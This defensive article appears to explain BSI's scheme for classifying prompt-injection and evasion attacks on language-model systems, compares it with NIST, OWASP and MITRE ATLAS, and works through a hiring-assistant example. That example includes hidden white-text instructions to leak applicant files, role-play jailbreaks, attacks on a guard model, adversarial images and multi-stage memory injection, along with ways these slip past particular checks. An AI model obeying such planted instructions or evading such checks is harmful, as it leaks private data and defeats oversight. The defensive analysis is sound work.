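| Data and execution | Sandboxing, which isolates processes from one another; least privilege, which gives the model only the permissions it needs |
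| External interaction | Design patterns such as dual LLM and plan-then-execute; a minimum of actions that the model can trigger |
| Organisation and management | Labels on data that the model generates; a traceable basis for decisions; procedures for handling incidents |

Paganini also mentions retrieval from trusted sources, monitoring for anomalies, adversarial testing, and asking the user to confirm before the system acts.

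Least privilege and the limit on actions are similar defences, but a system can have one without the other. Suppose an assistant can read every file in a company but can only write drafts. Its actions are limited but its access is too broad, so an attacker could get it to put secrets in a draft, though a person would still have to send it. If the assistant can read only one folder but can email anyone, an attacker could obtain only that folder's contents, without needing a person to send them.

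Hussain reports that BSI suggests starting with three measures: minimising the model's actions, labels and reasoning for data and actions, and structured prompts. None of them requires software to recognise an attack, so a new disguise doesn't automatically defeat them. Structured prompts are probably the weakest, because a model can fail to follow the structure. The three measures also do little against a jailbreak that aims to produce forbidden text, since the model needs no tool to write it. An operator mainly worried about jailbreaks will need filters and a better-trained model from the start.

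The four levels show an operator where to install a measure, but not which attack it stops. To address that problem, BSI had added a table to its 2024 guide to generative AI that cross-references risks and countermeasures. It had also moved the countermeasures for language models into a single chapter, because some of them counter several risks. The 2025 guide includes a checklist and use cases that show how to build the measures into a system. Hussain advises starting with a risk analysis and deriving the checklist from it, which makes sense because a list of measures is little help to an operator who doesn't know which attacks to expect.

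BSI does not claim that any of this will stop every attack. The Decoder quotes its statement that "there is no single bullet proof solution for mitigating evasion attacks". In the announcement that Paganini quotes, BSI says that the measures can make attacks more difficult or reduce the damage. These are two separate benefits, and a simple estimate shows why the difference matters:

expected damage = (number of attacks) × (chance that one succeeds) × (damage from one success)

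Suppose a company receives 200 malicious job applications a year, 2 percent of them succeed, and each success leaks all 500 applicant files that the assistant can read. The expected damage is 200 × 0.02 × 500, or 2,000 leaked files a year. A filter that stops half of the successful attacks reduces this to 1,000. Limiting the assistant to 10 files at a time reduces it to 40. If attackers then find a method that works twice as often, the expected damage rises to 2,000 files with the filter and 80 with the limit. However, an assistant that reads only 10 files at a time can't easily compare 500 applicants.

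### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE classify attacks

Other bodies classify the same attacks by different criteria. NIST's 2025 taxonomy uses the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. OWASP sorts evasion attacks by what the attacker knows, whether the change is digital or physical, and whether it is diffuse or localised. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS groups each technique by tactic, meaning its purpose in an attack, such as gathering information or causing damage.

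| Question | BSI | NIST | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Own axis | In the names of attacks | Diffuse or localised change; misleading data or instructions | In the names of techniques |
| Visibility to humans | Own axis, as obfuscation | No axis | No axis | No axis |
| Entry point | Own axis | Partly, under capabilities | Digital or physical | In the names of some techniques |
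| Attacked component | Own axis | No axis | No axis | No axis |
| Attacker position | Own axis | Partly, under capabilities | Direct or indirect injection | In the names of some techniques |
| Attacker knowledge | No axis | Own axis | Own axis | Partly, as ways of gaining access to a model |
| Life-cycle stage | Attacks on a system in use | Own axis | Separate chapters | Techniques for all stages |
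| Goal | Own parameter | Own axis | Described for each threat | The purpose of each step |

Most of the differences follow from each scheme's purpose. NIST wants a common vocabulary for the whole field, including attacks on training and on systems that produce no text, so it needs axes for system type and life-cycle stage. BSI's readers mostly control only the system around the model, so BSI can leave out the life cycle but needs axes for entry point and attacked component. OWASP's distinction between digital and physical changes comes from attacks on cameras and other sensors.

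ATLAS serves people who record attacks and compare them with earlier ones, so it treats an attack as a series of steps and gives each technique a number. An unofficial index, *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, lists "Agentic Resource Consumption" as ATLAS technique AML.T0034.002. Two companies can use a number like this to establish that they have met the same technique, but not to find out whether a human reviewer could have seen the attack.

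BSI's parameters, as Deutscher Präventionstag lists them, don't include attacker knowledge. That is understandable, because the customer of a hosted model can't control what outsiders learn about it. But the customer may still rely on query limits, which do little if the attacker can test attacks on another copy of the same product. An operator who uses BSI's scheme should therefore also ask what the attacker knows wherever a defence depends on the attacker having to experiment.

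Catalogues without separate axes can also put similar methods under different names. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists jailbreaks, prompt injections and evasion attacks as separate types. The jailbreaks include PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts to attack another. Some of the evasion attacks also use language models to write inputs that fool other models, but these inputs are meant to get past detection or classification. The two headings separate attacks by target and goal even where the method is much the same. Separate axes let an analyst record both the similarity and the difference.

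### Three attacks on a hiring assistant

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to read job applications. Applicants upload a CV and scans of their certificates. An image filter rejects scans that look forged, and a guard model checks all text. The main model then ranks the applicants and writes summaries for a recruiter. It can also open any applicant's files and send email. The company forbids it to consider applicants' family plans or health.

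In the first attack, the recruiter asks the assistant to play a consultant in an invented training exercise and rank the applicants by how likely they are to take parental leave. In the second, an applicant adds white text to a CV telling the assistant to rank that applicant first and email the other applicants' files to an outside address. In the third, an attacker uploads a forged certificate with tiny pixel changes that cause the image filter to accept it.

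| Axis | Recruiter's role play | Hidden instruction in a CV | Altered certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Role and context framing | Override | Tuned pixel changes |
| Visibility | Visible and recognisable | Not visible | Not visible |
| Entry point | User prompt | Uploaded file | Uploaded file |
| Attacked component | Main model | Main model | Image filter |
| Attacker position | User | Outside author | Outside author |

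To defend against the recruiter's request, the company needs a better-trained main model and a check on the model's answers that covers discrimination. It can also identify the recruiter and close the account. Marking outside content would not help, since the request contains none.

The two applicants' attacks share an entry point and an attacker position, and both are invisible to humans, but they need different defences. Removing white text from the CV doesn't change the certificate's pixels. Adversarial training of the image filter would help against the altered certificate, but not against the instruction in the CV. The company can also ask the university whether it awarded the degree, and no change to the certificate's pixels can affect the answer.

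### Changing one answer at a time

The hidden instruction is the most useful of the three attacks to vary. Suppose the company has four defences against it. Software compares the text extracted from each uploaded file with the text that appears on the page. The main model has been trained to ignore instructions in applications. The recruiter must approve every email. The software sends email only to addresses on a list that the IT department maintains.

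If the applicant changes only the mechanism, the white text might list the qualifications in the job advertisement at length instead of giving an instruction. It can no longer trigger an email, but it may still raise the applicant's ranking. Training the model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help, because the text contains none. Comparing the page with the extracted text still reveals the white text. Without that comparison, the company would have to check each claimed qualification against other evidence, such as a reference.

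Now suppose the applicant prints the original instruction in ordinary black letters on page 14 of a portfolio. The comparison finds nothing, because the page and the extracted text match. Human review becomes useful again, but only if somebody reads page 14. The company could use software to highlight any sentence that seems to address a machine and show the recruiter those sentences first.

The applicant can also defeat the comparison by moving the white text to a new entry point, a personal website whose address is in the CV. If the assistant opens the link, it reads text that never went through the check on uploads. The applicant can even show a harmless page at first and add the instruction later. The company has to either stop the assistant from opening links or save a copy of each page and run the same check on that copy before the model reads it.

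If the white text instead tells the guard model to rate the whole file as harmless, the attacked component becomes the guard model. This can work when the guard model is a language model that follows instructions. The main model's training doesn't affect the guard model's rating, so the company would need a guard model with similar training, or one that only returns a score and has never learned to follow instructions. The company should also not give a file extra privileges just because the guard model has passed it.

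Finally, the recruiter could add the white text to a friend's CV before the assistant reads it. The mechanism, visibility, entry point and attacked component stay the same, but the attacker is now the person who approves emails, so that approval no longer protects against the attack. A second person would have to approve unusual messages. The company could also store a digital fingerprint of each file on arrival, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone edited the CV after that, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored one.

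Of the original attack and its five variants, the page comparison detects the original, the list of qualifications, the text aimed at the guard model and the recruiter's addition. The fixed address list prevents the leak in the original, the printed instruction, the website and the recruiter's addition. Neither measure works against all six, but at least one works against each, because they rely on different properties of the attack. Two more ways of finding white text would not have helped against the printed instruction or the website.

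This count leaves out part of what the applicant wanted. With the printed instruction and the website, the address list prevents the leak, but the model may still rank the applicant first. BSI is therefore right to list the attacker's objective alongside the other parameters. Two attacks can be classified the same way on all five axes, yet a limit on email will stop only the one that needs email.

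### Defences for each answer

The table below applies the same reasoning to systems in general. "Loses its effect" means that the defence adds little against an attack with that property, though it may still help against other attacks.

| Axis | Answer | Defence that loses its effect | Defence that becomes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Override | Training that covers only harmful requests | A priority among instructions, and limits on actions |
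| Mechanism | Role and context framing | Filter for improbable text | More varied safety training, and a check on answers |
| Mechanism | Spreading over turns | Check on each message alone | Check on the whole conversation |
| Mechanism | Encoding | Filter that reads only the original text | Decoding before the filter |
| Mechanism | Tuned changes to an image | Training on random noise | Adversarial training or smoothing |
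| Visibility | Not perceptible | Human review of the normal display | Normalisation, or a display of what the model receives |
| Visibility | Perceptible but overlooked | Comparison of page and extracted text | Highlighting for the reviewer |
| Entry point | User prompt | Special rules for outside content | Checks on the prompt itself |
| Entry point | File, email or web page | Checks on the user's prompt | Marking of outside content, and a plan fixed in advance |
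| Entry point | Memory or another agent | Checks only where the text first came in | A record of origin that stays with the text |
| Attacked component | Preprocessor | Further training of the main model | A different algorithm, or a preview of its output |
| Attacked component | Filter | A second filter trained on the same examples | A check that uses different information |
| Attacked component | Main model | Relying on the model's own judgement | Limits that software outside the model enforces |
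| Attacker position | User | Confirmation by that user | Account limits, and approval by someone else |
| Attacker position | Outside author | Blocking the user | Limits on what outside content can trigger |
| Attacker position | Supplier | Approval once, at installation | A new review after every change |
| Attacker position | Insider | Trust in internal documents | A log of edits |

To use the table, an operator looks up all five answers for each attack and collects the necessary defences. A defence that appears for many plausible attacks is usually a good one to install first. If a defence appears in the third column for one answer and the fourth for another, the operator needs it for some attacks but can't rely on it alone.

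### Whether the axes are independent

The variants of the hidden instruction are a small test of the scheme. Each answer could change while the other four stayed the same, and every change affected the choice of defences. So none of the five axes is redundant, at least for this attack.

That doesn't make the axes fully independent, because some answers on one axis can't be combined with some answers on another. White letters, for example, can't arrive through a microphone. A user who types a jailbreak into a private chat usually has nobody to hide it from, so visible attacks will be more common among users than among outside authors. An analyst who knows the attacker's position can therefore often guess the visibility, but will sometimes be wrong.

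BSI's own lists overlap as well. Hussain places the obfuscation attack, with Base64 encoding as its example, under mechanism, but the presence and type of obfuscation is a separate parameter, so an analyst could record a Base64 request under one or both. Logs also appear twice, as an entry point and as a hiding place, which is reasonable because a log can be both a channel into the system and a place reviewers rarely look. For encodings, the classification would be clearer if visibility covered only what people can see and mechanism covered disguises meant to fool software.

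These overlaps matter when somebody uses the scheme to plan tests. Hussain names seven mechanisms, and there are four answers for hiding (none of the three kinds, or one of them) and four entry points, which gives

7 × 4 × 4 = 112

combinations before the tester has considered components or positions. Many of these make no sense, such as invisible font colour in a plain-text log. A tester who tried all 112 equally often would waste much of the effort. It is more efficient to list the channels that the system actually has, ask who can write to each, and combine only the mechanisms and disguises that the channel can carry.

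### Whether two analysts would agree

A classification is of limited use if two people put the same attack in different places. BSI's check that its countermeasures exist in current tools doesn't settle this, because it concerns the measures and not the coding of attacks. To measure agreement, two analysts would have to code the same incident reports separately. The usual measure for one axis is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

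κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts code 100 attacks as visible or not visible. Each calls 70 of them visible, and they agree on 80. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, so the agreement is much less impressive than the 80 percent figure suggests. Disagreements also add up across axes. If the analysts agree 90 percent of the time on each of five axes, and their disagreements are independent, they will give the same complete description to only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of attacks.

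Analysts are more likely to disagree about how to classify some attacks than others. The Decoder mentions that instructions hidden in an email's HTML, the code that describes how the email should look, compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches many sources and writes a report. One analyst might classify the entry point as email, while another might choose tool output if the system fetched the email through a tool. The disagreement does little harm here because both answers lead to the same treatment of outside content.

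The choice matters more when a user has copied the text from a website. An analyst who codes the user as the attacker will recommend account limits, which would punish the victim. Visibility is similarly hard to code for the gaming app's datasheet, because a careful reader could see the manipulation but the usual reader does not, and "visible" could refer to either reader.

Written rules would remove much of this uncertainty. For example, they could define the attacker's position as that of the person who wrote the crafted content, even if someone else delivered it, and the entry point as the first channel through which the content reached the system. For visibility, the analyst could name the reviewer and the display, as in "a recruiter reading the formatted CV". A study of agreement should also ask each analyst to choose defences. The rules need more attention if different labels lead to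 different defences, such as when one analyst would block a customer and another would restrict a tool in response to the same attack.

*LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* derives some of its technique labels from keywords. Keyword matching is consistent, since it always gives the same description the same label, but the label can still be wrong. It may miss an attack whose description uses different words, or label a harmless request that contains the keywords as an attack.

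### Attacks with several stages

The five axes describe one crafted input and one failure, but an attack on a group of agents may involve several of each. Suppose the hiring assistant reads a CV containing hidden text and copies an instruction from that text into its notes. A week later, a second agent, which arranges interviews, reads the notes and sends confidential files to the address they contain.

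| Axis | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Override | Override |
| Visibility | Not visible on the page | Visible to anyone who opens the notes |
| Entry point | Uploaded file | Memory |
| Attacked component | Main model of the hiring assistant | Main model of the scheduling agent |
| Attacker position | Outside author | Outside author, through the hiring assistant |

An analyst who classified only the first step would recommend comparing the page with the extracted text. One who classified only the second would recommend reviewing the notes and restricting who can receive email. All these measures are useful, but neither classification shows that the company lost track of where the instruction came from when the assistant wrote the note. The scheme can cover attacks with several stages if the analyst describes each step separately and records how the content passed from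 one to the next. ATLAS already treats an attack as a series of techniques, so an analyst could use it to order the steps and then add BSI's answers for each one.

This works only if the company has kept the necessary records. OWASP recommends an audit trail that includes the agent's identity, each action and its target, whether the rules permitted it, and identifiers that connect events across agents and sessions. The agents must not be able to change these records. In the hiring example, the identifiers should let an investigator trace the email to the note and the note to the CV. Without them, the email would look like a mistake by the scheduling agent, and the company might retrain the wrong model.

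OWASP also recommends comparing an agent's stated plan with the tools it then uses, because a mismatch can reveal that the agent has departed from its task. It cautions that the reasoning a model writes down is only output and may not match the computation behind its actions. The comparison would also miss the attack on the scheduling agent, which read the planted instruction before it made its plan. The plan includes the email, so it matches the agent's actions. A useful check would compare those actions with the recruiter's original request.

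Some attacks are spread across several inputs. Several applicants might each submit a CV with one harmless-looking fragment, which the assistant combines into an instruction when it summarises the CVs together. BSI's multi-turn manipulation is similar, but it takes place in a conversation with one user, whereas these fragments come from different people and may arrive on different days. An analyst who codes each CV separately would find nothing to record. The analyst therefore has to describe all the documents the model received together, and the company has to run its checks on the same set.
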